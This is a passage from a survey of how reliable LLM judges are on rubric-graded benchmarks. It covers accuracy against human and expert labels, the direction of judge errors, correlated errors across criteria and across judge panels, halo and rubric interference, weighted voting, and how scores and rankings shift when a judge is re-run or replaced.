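Peng and colleagues tested 18 judges and accessed the closed ones between 17 April and 18 May 2026. Each judge's score is the average of its balanced accuracies on four categories of criteria.

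| Judge | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8% | 74.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.9% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges score nearly as well as the annotators. The comparison slightly favours the annotators, because their answers became the final labels wherever the two groups agreed. On coding sessions, the internal group scored 86.2%, below both GPT-5.4 and Gemini.

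Judges that perform similarly on reports can differ widely on coding sessions. Qwen3.5-27B scores less than 2 points below GPT-5.4 on reports but 15 points below it on coding. Peng and colleagues attribute the greater difficulty of coding sessions to the length of the records and the failed attempts, retries and repairs in them. Scores also vary within a domain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 87.8% on planning criteria and 72.1% on tool-use criteria.

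Small gaps in the coding column mean little because only 145 of the 843 coding cases are unmet, and those are spread over four categories. Planning has about 90 cases, of which about 15 are unmet if the share is the same as in the whole domain. One more mistake on those 15 would lower a judge's overall coding score by 0.8 points. Two or three changed verdicts could reverse the order of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

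A judge's score also depends on the prompt. Peng and colleagues tested a stricter prompt on a fifth of the cases, telling judges to credit a criterion only if the output satisfied it explicitly and completely. On coding sessions, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A model's published accuracy therefore may not hold with another team's prompt, even on the same kind of task.

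### Judges tested since September 2026

More recent models still make these errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three LLM judges with two "decision models", classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. The LLM judges came from their makers' cheaper ranges and were tested on 19 September. Two of the nine test sets use only yes/no criteria. One contains students' chemistry answers marked by teaching assistants, and the other contains chatbot replies from HealthBench. The figures are plain accuracy.

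| Judge | Kind | Chemistry | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | decision model | 81.0% | 77.1% |
| Perplexity's Decider (tested 7 October) | decision model | 80.3% | 75.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | LLM | 79.2% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | LLM | 77.8% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | LLM | 76.1% | 79.6% |

Each of the five judges was wrong on about a fifth to a third of the criteria. Writing an explanation gave the LLM judges no clear advantage. Jev was significantly more accurate than GPT-5.6 Luna on both sets and than Gemini 3.8 Flash on the chemistry set. No LLM judge was significantly more accurate than Jev on either set.

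These figures are well below those from RuVerBench, although the judges are newer. The gap doesn't show that judges got worse over the summer, because this test used LLM judges from cheaper model ranges and a different measure, and Peng and colleagues had removed the ambiguous criteria before they started.

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, November 2026) is the newest audit and has clearer criteria and more expensive labels. AI agents attempted 24 tasks typical of junior investment bankers, such as building a valuation spreadsheet and an accompanying presentation. Two practising bankers checked all 2,464 rubric criteria in the original files and agreed on 92.1% of them (kappa 0.82). A senior reviewer then settled disagreements and corrected mistakes.

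The main measure is F1 for unmet criteria, which combines the share of unmet criteria that the judge catches with the share of its rejections that are correct. A perfect judge scores 1. The judge models ran inside Gandalf, a program that lets a model open the files and run calculations before it gives a verdict. Newer and larger models were not always better judges. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 0.895 in a single run. GPT-5.4 scored 0.892, the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini 0.883, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.866 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.864. GPT-6.1-Sol, a newer model, scored 0.849.

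Criteria that can be checked by finding one fact in one place were the easiest to judge. With Gemini 3 Flash as its model, the judging program Gandalf was wrong on 4.8% of criteria about a stated figure and 4.9% of those about required sections or files. It was wrong on 16.1% of criteria about visual presentation and 15.4% of those that require tracing a number from one part of the work to another. Dücker and colleagues ran three other judging programs with the same model, and all three had error rates of at least 14% on both harder types.

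Across the audits with human labels, the strongest judges of 2026 reach about 85% to 95% balanced accuracy when the criteria are clear. Balanced accuracy calculated from the banking audit's counts is 90% for Gemini 3 Flash and 93% for GPT-5.4. Cheap judges on criteria that nobody has screened for ambiguity do noticeably worse.

### How far to trust the labels

An audit treats its reference labels as correct, so it can be no more reliable than the people or models that supplied them. The labelers' expertise matters a great deal for professional work. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges with expert verdicts on more than 3,400 cases from ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks. With the paper's own prompt, kappa ranged from 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.58 for GPT-5 mini. When people without the relevant expertise labeled 367 of the criteria again, they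 matched the experts on 64.0%, while GPT-5 mini matched them on 72.5%. If the non-experts had supplied the reference labels, many of GPT-5 mini's correct verdicts would have counted as errors.

Experts also disagree with each other. The two bankers reached a kappa of 0.82, but the legal and financial experts behind PRBench agreed with one another no better than with the judge, so that audit can't show whether a better judge would agree with them more often. Bankers may simply agree more often when a criterion requires a value to be within 5% of a stated figure.

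Labels from a panel of models have a different weakness, because the models can agree more without being more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric's wording without using human labels made judges agree more with one another but not with people. Pan and colleagues therefore needed their human check, but its 160 cases are a small sample.

Auditors also leave out cases they can't label reliably, as Pan and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both did. But a benchmark in use still scores those criteria, and judges may disagree on them. An audit of only the clear criteria doesn't measure how much these disagreements change the final score.

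### Which way judges err

Balanced accuracy and F1, like plain accuracy, don't show whether a judge more often passes unmet criteria or fails met ones. Dücker and colleagues publish enough counts to calculate this for three judge models. The counts are per-run averages over the 2,464 criteria, 66.3% of which the bankers judged to be met.

| Judge model in Gandalf | False positives | False negatives | Sensitivity | Specificity | Criteria judged met |
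|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 115 | 111 | 93% | 86% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37 | 156 | 90% | 96% | 61.5% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 22 | 266 | 84% | 97% | 56.4% |

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol have similar F1 scores, and Dücker and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them. Yet GPT-6.1-Sol would score the same work 10 points lower. Gemini 3 Flash's score is almost exactly right here partly by luck. Its errors cancel out when responses meet about 67% of the criteria (its fixed point), and these responses met 66.3%. It would score a better set of responses too low. GPT-6.1-Sol is no worse at telling agents apart, with a Youden's J of 0.81 against 0.79 for Gemini 3 Flash.

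A judge's strictness also changes with the task. Peng and colleagues read the errors of three leading judges and found that GPT-5.4 was strict on coding sessions, where it often treated optional conditions as required, but lenient on research reports, where it accepted partial reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 overlooked missing steps in coding sessions but was strict about facts and formatting in reports. In one case it rejected an answer that described the right GitHub filters, because the answer did not call them a necessary safeguard. Gemini 3.1 Pro was lenient on both kinds of task. These descriptions come from reading a sample of mistakes rather than from published counts, so they don't show how large each tendency is.

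A judge's errors also depend on the evidence it can see. Dücker and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash in a second program, Agent-as-a-Judge, which follows a more fixed procedure when it reads files. False positives rose from 115 to 296 and false negatives from 111 to 159. On a separate set of personal tasks, such as sending messages and booking appointments, they ran the same model in a program that gave it only text extracted from the results. The model credited half of the criteria the agent had met, compared with 96% in Gandalf. The judge often had to establish whether a message had been sent, which is hard to tell from extracted text.

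When Dücker and colleagues gave Gandalf a one-page general guide to banking conventions, it rejected criteria 2.2 percentage points more often, with no measurable change in F1.

Other tests don't show a common direction of error either. On Zhu's science answers, which included decoy sentences, almost all of Claude Haiku 4.5's errors were false positives. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which concerns human rights rather than rubrics, three of four judges missed violations more often than they wrongly reported them, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Rao and Callison-Burch also used seven test sets in which people rated most qualities on a scale. On six of them, Jev and all three LLM judges gave lower average ratings than people did. In *ComplexIF* (2026), three judges scored the same responses from 14 models, and GPT-5.5 was the strictest for 13 of them. Without reference labels, this shows only that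 GPT-5.5 was stricter than the other two judges.

The responses alone can also determine whether a judge's errors raise or lower the average score, as the fixed point implies. In RuVerBench, the research reports meet 39% of their criteria and the coding sessions meet 83%. If a judge were right on 90% of both met and unmet criteria in each domain, it would make 98 false positives and 63 false negatives on the reports, and their average score would be about 2 points too high. On the coding sessions, it would make about 15 false positives and 70 false negatives, and the average would be between 6 and 7 points too low.

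## When errors come together: within a response and across judges

An audit's count of wrong verdicts doesn't show whether they fall in the same responses or whether a second judge would repeat them. A judge that overlooks the third sentence of the landlord's email may miss both the hours and the advice about the jug. Errors that occur together like this make a score less certain than the number of verdicts suggests. Adding judges helps less if they all overlook the same sentence.

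### What correlated verdicts are worth

Count a verdict's error as +1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 for a correct verdict. Let σ² be the variance of one such error and ρ the average correlation between the errors of two verdicts. The error in the average of k verdicts then has the variance

variance = (σ² / k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance shrinks in proportion to k. If ρ is 1, k verdicts are no better than one. In between, they reduce the variance as much as a smaller number of independent verdicts would:

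effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

When the correlation ρ is positive, the effective number of independent verdicts stays below 1/ρ, however large the actual number k is. At a correlation of 0.2, a thousand verdicts are equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

A confidence interval for a benchmark score can be calculated with the same formulas, using the correlation between the verdicts themselves. Verdicts on one response tend to agree, partly because a good response meets many criteria and partly because the judge's errors cluster. Suppose 200 responses with ten criteria each get an average score of 80%, and verdicts on the same response have a correlation of 0.2. Treating all 2,000 verdicts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 80% ± 1.8 points. But the ten verdicts on a response provide only as much information as 10/2.8, or about 3.6, independent verdicts. The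 2,000 verdicts are therefore equivalent to about 714 independent ones, and the interval should be ± 2.9 points. The narrower interval would contain the model's long-run average score from this judge only about 76% of the time.

The easiest fix is to average the verdicts within each response and calculate the interval from the spread of the 200 response scores, which doesn't require estimating ρ.

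Clustered errors can also make a score more accurate. With independent errors, the flawless six-criterion response passed all-or-nothing scoring 73.5% of the time. It would pass 95% of the time if the false negatives always occurred together.

### One criterion at a time or all at once

A judge can check a whole rubric in one call or each criterion in a separate call. One call takes less compute because the judge processes the response only once. But in a single call the judge writes its verdicts in sequence, so each verdict can depend on the other criteria and on what the judge has already written about them.

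Pan and colleagues compared the two methods on a sample of their Easy and Hard cases, with and without a written explanation before each verdict. The figures are balanced accuracies.

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, with reasoning | 77.4% | 82.2% |
| All together, with reasoning | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One at a time, verdict only | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| All together, verdict only | 61.0% | 63.4% |

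The test is biased towards separate calls. Its cases are ones on which the labelling models, including GPT-4.1, disagreed in whole-rubric calls, and the same models set the Easy labels in separate calls. With reasoning, separate calls raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 16 points on Easy cases but only 4 on Hard ones. For Qwen2.5-32B, the gains were 11 and 5 points. On Hard cases that involve a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, both judges did better with the whole rubric, GPT-4.1 by 6 points and Qwen2.5-32B by 4.

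Peng and colleagues tested six judges against human labels, which don't favour judging criteria together or separately. Putting several criteria into one call still lowered accuracy, much more on coding sessions than on research reports.

The loss may be smaller for recent judges on short texts. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch ran their three LLM judges with separate calls and with whole-rubric calls. Whole-rubric calls cut the cost of GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash by nearly half and hardly changed how the LLM judges compared with Jev, the decision model. Of 27 accuracy differences, 8 were significant with separate calls and 7 with whole-rubric calls. However, most of these test sets use graded scales.

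### When one criterion changes another's verdict

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), published in August, measures how often a verdict changes when the response stays the same and only the surrounding criteria change. Its four tests compare verdicts on a criterion

- alone and within the full rubric,
- in a small set of criteria and a larger one,
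- with the criteria in different orders, and
- with and without added criteria from unrelated conversations.

Each test has three measures: agreement (the share of criteria whose verdict stays the same), kappa, and exact match (the share of responses on which every verdict stays the same).

On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria (kappa 0.78) whether it judged each one alone or within the full rubric, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 73.3% and 8%. Shuffling the criteria also changed about 10% of Qwen3-32B's verdicts. Chance variation explains little of this, because every judge gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when it repeated the same task.

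The changed verdicts don't seem to cluster. With exactly eight criteria, Qwen3-32B's agreement on individual verdicts was 88.4%. If each verdict changed independently, all eight would match in 37% of responses (0.884⁸). The observed figure was 35%. For the other three judges, the same calculation comes within two points of the observed figure. The test set had only about 50 conversations, so the match is rough, but it suggests that interference tends to change scattered verdicts rather than many verdicts on the same response.

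A changed verdict isn't necessarily worse. The paper used GPT-4.1 as a reference on HealthBench, and the two smallest judges agreed with it more often when they read the whole rubric. Agreement rose from 72.9% to 77.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 70.2% to 72.6% for Llama, but fell slightly for the two larger judges. The paper acknowledges that related criteria can provide useful context. Its tests can't separate helpful influence from harmful influence.

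Its remedy, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), trains a judge to reason about each criterion as if the others were absent:

1. The judge evaluates a response against the whole rubric, and a program splits the output into one passage per criterion.
2. A slowly updated copy of the judge reads each passage with only that criterion in view and assigns probabilities to its words.
3. Training moves the judge's own probabilities towards the copy's. A second term in the training objective keeps the verdicts and formatting intact.

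No human labels are involved. On HealthBench, SARA raised exact match from 22% to 34% for Qwen3-8B and from 8% to 18% for Llama, but left Qwen3-32B at 36%. The gains were much larger on ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with marks from 0 to 4, where Qwen3-8B went from 22% to 59%.

SARA can't correct a mistake that the judge also makes when it sees the criterion alone. After training, Qwen3-8B was more consistent, but by agreement with GPT-4.1 it was not more accurate. Its whole-rubric verdicts on HealthBench matched GPT-4.1's on 73.1% of criteria, down from 77.3%.

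### Halo

A teacher's general impression of an essay can influence the separate marks for grammar, structure and argument. Psychologists call this *halo*, and it is one source of a positive ρ within a response. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 LLM judges for halo. The judges gave graded scores rather than yes/no verdicts, marking 977 Portuguese exam essays from 0 to 200 on each of five competencies.

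High marks for both grammar and argument may simply mean that the essay is good. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that predicts each mark from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty, then correlated the unexplained part of the marks between competencies. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 for individual judges.

It is unclear whether that is more halo than human raters show. Sunkavalli first compared the judges with trained raters of English essays, whose values were 0.00 to 0.07 on one set of essays and 0.26 on another. By that comparison, the judges looked at least as prone to halo as people. Sunkavalli then had the judges mark the same essays and fitted one model to judges and humans together. This time the judges' median was lower than the human values on both sets, at 0.19 against 0.36 to 0.47 on the first and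 0.37 against 0.53 to 0.59 on the second.

The human marks were the same in both analyses, but their halo estimates rose because the model was calibrated on a different group of raters. Sunkavalli warns that halo figures from studies with different calibrations or scoring tasks can't be compared, and treats the question about humans as open.

Marking each competency in a separate call reduced halo. Across the six cheaper judges tested this way, the median halo value fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six. If we treat these values as error correlations, which is only roughly right, five marks were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones before the change and 3.0 after it. Sunkavalli did not plan this test in advance and calls it exploratory.

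### Nine judges, two votes

Separate calls still leave the same model reading the same misleading sentence. A panel of different models might do better, since a majority vote removes any mistake that only a few of them make. (Panels can also dilute a judge's preference for its own model's responses, a separate problem covered later.)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how independent such a panel is. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task was not rubric judging. Given two sentences, the judges had to decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority answer of 100 people served as the reference label. Over 1,000 items, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the effective number of votes was

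9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that if the judges had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the panel would have been right on about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although picking the best judge requires labelled data. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

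Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.44 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.39 for other pairs. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Dropping Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. The first five judges provided about 90% of the effective votes.

Some of these shared errors may be fair disagreements, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people were divided. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

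Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem in newer models. Their judges chose the better of two responses, again without a rubric. These results come from 400 pairs:

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
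| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six leading models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All of the above | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The most accurate panel, which had three models, had the fewest effective votes. Effective votes measure how much averaging reduces scatter, so they don't show which panel is right most often. Adding five weak judges to the six leading models doubled that panel's effective votes and raised its majority accuracy by 1.5 points, but the three-model panel was still more accurate. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0% for the three-model panel.

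Wrong reference labels may account for part of the 0.56, because a wrong label counts as an error for every judge that answers correctly. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and three judges each make independent mistakes on 4% of the items. Each judge would be about 91% accurate against those labels, and any two judges' errors would have a correlation of about 0.51. So high correlations between very accurate judges are weak evidence of shared blind spots unless someone has checked the disputed labels.

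Pooling the votes can also produce false confidence. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 pairs and tested whether ten open-weight judges significantly preferred one set of responses. In one category, 28% of the samples showed a significant preference when every vote counted as a separate observation, but not when each pair counted once. In the mathematics and precise instruction-following categories, this happened in at most 2% of the samples.

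### Do rubric judges fail on the same items?

Rao and Callison-Burch provide the most direct evidence that different judges make the same mistakes. From each of the seven test sets that mainly use graded scales, they took the 12 wrong answers about which Jev was most confident, then looked at how the three LLM judges answered the same 84 questions. The LLM judges repeated Jev's mistake in 242 of 252 answers (96.0%). To allow for shared tendencies such as marking low, they calculated how often each LLM judge gave that same answer to other items with the same criterion and correct label, which predicts a repeat rate of 50.3%. For the second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the LLM judges repeated 86.5% of the mistakes, compared with a predicted 47.9%.

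On HealthBench, where verdicts are yes or no, the LLM judges repeated 44.4% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with the 24.8% expected if errors were independent. So yes/no judges also share errors, but to a lesser extent. Disputed labels probably matter here too, since in the graded sets with several human raters, the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors.

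No jury of these judges was significantly more accurate than the best single judge. Pan and colleagues found something similar on instruction-following criteria with human labels. When their four labelling models disagreed, the majority was right in only 69.5% of cases, and o3 alone was about ten percentage points more accurate.

### Weighting the votes

A majority vote gives a careless judge as much say as a careful one. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, describe a weighted vote that uses each judge's sensitivity and specificity. They propose it for deciding whether a criterion is clear enough to keep, but the formula, which dates from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, works just as well for verdicts:

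log-odds that the criterion is met = prior log-odds + the sum of all judges' votes

where a yes adds log[sensitivity / (1 − specificity)] and a no adds log[(1 − sensitivity) / specificity].

For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, a yes adds 1.56 to the log-odds (in natural logarithms) that the criterion is met, and a no subtracts 2.77. For a weaker judge, with 0.70 for both rates, a yes adds 0.85 and a no subtracts 0.85. If met and unmet were equally likely beforehand, and two such weak judges say yes while the better judge says no, the sum is −1.08. The probability that the criterion is met is then about 25%, although a majority vote would have counted it as met.

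Adding the votes is valid only if the judges' errors are independent given the true answer. Suppose the better judge votes yes and two other models always copy it. The formula treats these as three independent votes and gives a probability of 99%, but the copied votes add no evidence, so the probability should be 83%.

Correlated errors can also distort the weights. Without reference labels, each judge's sensitivity and specificity have to be estimated from how often the judges agree. Judges that share mistakes agree more often, so they look more reliable than they are and gain weight. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and did not use the weighted vote in their experiments.

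Kohli tested weighting on the nine-judge panel. A method that infers error rates from agreement between judges scored 70.7%, slightly below the simple majority's 72.0%. Weighting by accuracy measured on labelled items gave 72.2%. A third method, which gave less weight to judges with correlated errors, helped on one dataset and did worse than the majority on another. Hossain and colleagues used 100 labelled examples per dataset to choose between a majority vote and several alternatives, and selected the simple majority on each of eight datasets of factual claims.

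In their experiments, Chen and colleagues used a simpler filter, which keeps a criterion if all judges agree on it for enough responses. On legal tasks, this raised the kappa between the judges' majority verdicts and human labels from 0.60 to 0.74. Part of the gain may come from dropping the hardest criteria, and the filter can't detect a mistake that every judge makes. Before filtering, the LLM judges credited between 56% and 63% of the criteria on those tasks, while human labelers credited 47%, and a majority vote doesn't correct leniency that all the judges share.

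## What happens to scores and rankings when the judge is re-run or replaced

Two simple ways to look for wrong verdicts without a reference label are to run the same judge again and to run a different judge. Re-running the same judge reveals only errors that vary between runs, so a judge that accepts the landlord's misplaced phone number every time looks perfectly reliable. If a different judge rejects it, one of the two must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which one.

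Researchers keep a benchmark's responses fixed and let only the verdicts change. Re-running the judge shows how much a score varies by chance. Replacing the judge also changes the errors that the first judge repeats on every run, but errors that both judges make stay hidden.

### The same judge, ten times

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested whether a judge's verdicts are reproducible, as evaluators often assume, when its version is fixed and its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, is set to zero. Four judges each judged the same responses from ten models ten times. Most verdicts were pairwise, meaning that the judge decided whether a model's response was better than, worse than or equal to a fixed baseline model's. These comparisons used 500 prompts from the benchmark Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2. A model's score is its win rate, with a tie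 counted as half a win.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, two runs disagreed on an average of 4.9% of the Arena-Hard verdicts and 5.3% of the AlpacaEval verdicts. About one in eight verdicts changed at least once across ten runs, and on those verdicts, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

The rankings were much steadier. No model's overall result against the baseline switched between a win and a loss, and the top three and top five contained the same models in every run. But Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, which are adjacent in the middle of the AlpacaEval ranking, swapped places in four of the ten runs.

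Rankings from some of the other judges were less steady between runs. In the Arena-Hard results below, Kendall's τ compares the rankings from two runs, and the last two columns give the share of run pairs in which the set of leading models differed.

| Judge | Verdicts that differ between two runs | Average τ | Top three differ | Top five differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.98 | 0% | 36–56% |
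| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 0.92 | 0% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 0.96 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 0.90 | 51–62% | 38% |

The ranges depend on how one breaks exact ties. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed about the same number of verdicts, but only Sonnet's top three changed order. Haiku changed almost none, but two models were so nearly tied for fifth place that those few changes decided which of them made the top five.

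The true rates of change may be higher, because Ayyagari did not disable caching and the provider may have returned some stored verdicts instead of new ones.

### Changed verdicts and changed ranks

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) draws a more worrying conclusion from similar data. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two responses to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from the majority verdict. At that rate, a benchmark of 100 questions would have a "noise budget" of 13.6 changed outcomes per run. Yagubyan argues that this could reverse the order of models up to 10 points apart with "non-trivial probability".

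The rate is high partly because Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality, ran the judges at a temperature of 1 and shuffled the order of the responses. With the order shuffled, a judge that favors whichever response comes first would contradict itself. At a temperature of 0, the rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

The share of verdicts that change between runs doesn't determine how often rankings change. Some changed verdicts help a model and others hurt it, and only the net effect moves its score. Suppose two models are each compared with the same baseline on 100 questions, and every verdict independently has a 13.6% chance of going against the judge's usual answer. Each win rate then has a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and the gap between them has a standard deviation of 4.8 points. A 10-point lead in the judge's long-run averages would be reversed in about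 2% of runs, and a 5-point lead in about 15%. With 1,000 questions, ten times as many verdicts would change, but the 5-point lead would be reversed in fewer than one run in 1,000.

The same calculation roughly matches the results for the two Llama models, whose AlpacaEval win rates were 39.6% and 39.3%. With 805 prompts and a 5.3% chance that two runs disagree on a verdict, the gap between the models should have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. A 0.3-point lead should then disappear in roughly 36% of runs, and it disappeared in four out of ten.

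The choice of prompts usually adds more uncertainty than variation between the judge's runs. Ayyagari repeatedly resampled each benchmark's prompts and checked, for models next to each other in the ranking, whether the higher-ranked one stayed ahead at least 95% of the time. On Arena-Hard with Gemini as the judge, six of the nine pairs failed this test. Six still failed after the differences between runs were averaged out, so a perfectly repeatable judge would have left most of the pairs unresolved. Across all the judges and both benchmarks, variation between runs added at most one unresolved pair to those already caused by prompt sampling.

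A judge can give nearly the same verdicts every time it is run and still be wrong. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on pairwise comparisons, showing each pair of responses in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability above 0.95, where 1 means identical verdicts in every run. But one position won 62.5% of Gemini's comparisons and 69% of Qwen's, whereas an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time. Re-running either judge would reproduce this bias almost exactly.

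### Re-running yes/no verdicts

A pairwise verdict tends to change between runs when the two responses are about equally good. A yes/no verdict tends to change when it is unclear whether the response meets the criterion, for example when a judge has to decide whether "we regret any inconvenience" is an apology. Responses clearly meet or fail many of the criteria in a rubric, so the rates of change found in pairwise studies don't apply to rubric verdicts. As with pairwise verdicts, though, run-to-run changes in yes/no verdicts partly cancel out in an average.

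The available figures suggest that re-running a judge changes its results on yes/no criteria only slightly. In the study of rubric interference described earlier, judges repeated at least 98% of their verdicts when the input was identical. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, compared Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts with physicians' labels in three runs. The model's balanced F1, a measure of agreement, stayed between 0.845 and 0.852.

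All-or-nothing scores are more sensitive to verdicts that change between runs. Suppose two runs disagree on 2% of verdicts, independently, and a response usually passes all six of its criteria. Its all-or-nothing score would then differ between the runs about 11% of the time. These changes still average out across hundreds of prompts, but it takes more prompts.

### One model, three judges, 25 points

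Replacing the judge can change a score much more than re-running the same one. Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 judge the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responses to CFBench, an instruction-following benchmark with yes/no criteria. When each judge checked all of an instruction's criteria in one call and gave no reasons, the scores ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. When the judges took one criterion at a time and explained each verdict, the range narrowed to 62% to 74%.

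The responses were the same every time, so the whole spread came from the judges and how they were used. Two papers could report scores of 80% and 55% for this model from the same responses. Careful prompting halved the spread to 12 points. The responses had no reference labels, so the experiment can't show which score was most accurate.

The experiment also doesn't show whether rankings would change, because it covers only one model. A judge that inflates every model's score equally would leave their order unchanged.

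*ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents with yes/no checklists, shows how a clear difference in strictness can leave a ranking almost intact. Two judges gave verdicts on the same 9,874 checklist items:

| | Qwen3.8 Flash: pass | Qwen3.8 Flash: fail |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: pass | 8,043 | 67 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: fail | 648 | 1,116 |

Qwen and DeepSeek agreed on 92.8% of the items. In about ten of every eleven disagreements, Qwen passed the item and DeepSeek failed it, so Qwen passed 88.0% of the items overall and DeepSeek 82.1%. But on a smaller set of 20 tasks that all seven agents had attempted, the two judges' rankings of the agents had a Spearman correlation of 0.964.

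### What a rank correlation measures

Spearman's ρ compares the positions of m models in two rankings. If d is the difference between a model's two positions, then, without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) / [m × (m² − 1)]

With seven models, one swap between neighbours in the ranking adds 2 to the sum of squared rank differences and gives a Spearman correlation of 0.964, the value for the two ARE-bench judges. Kendall's τ is based on pairs of models instead. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order is (1 − τ)/2.

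Both measures depend heavily on which models are in the table. If the best model scores 90% and the worst 40%, most pairs are so far apart that almost any judge will order them correctly, and these pairs keep the correlation high. A swap between first and second place lowers the correlation no more than one between ninth and tenth. So a correlation of 0.99 is weak evidence about the order of two models half a point apart, such as Hy4 Preview and GLM-5.3 on LifeSearch.

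### Pairwise judges that disagree about the order

Ayyagari found that rankings differed much more between judges than between runs of one judge. On Arena-Hard, τ was 0.87 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 0.64 between Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning those two judges ordered about 8 of the 45 pairs of models differently. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed on about 13 pairs (τ = 0.42). The judges agreed more on AlpacaEval, where τ ranged from 0.87 to 0.96.

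The low Arena-Hard figures may exaggerate the problem. A length limit cut off about 13% of the responses, and the judges may have treated unfinished responses differently.

Ayyagari also tested 15 orderings expected in advance, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs. Across all the judges that tested them, only eight held in every run, while ten held in most of each judge's runs.

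### Why more responses did not help

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, worked out which kinds of error a larger sample can reduce. They used the benchmarks MT-Bench, which has 80 two-turn questions scored from 1 to 10, and MindEval, which has 50 simulated mental-health support sessions scored from 1 to 5. Five models both wrote the responses and served as judges.

They treat each score as the model's average score from the whole panel of judges plus four deviations: how hard the question is for this model, how good this particular response happens to be, how generous the judge is to this model, and a residual for everything else. Write V for the variance of each deviation. With n questions, m responses to each, and K judges drawn at random from a panel of T, the variance of the benchmark score is

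V(question)/n + V(response)/(n × m) + V(residual)/(n × m × K) + [V(judge)/K] × (T − K)/(T − 1)

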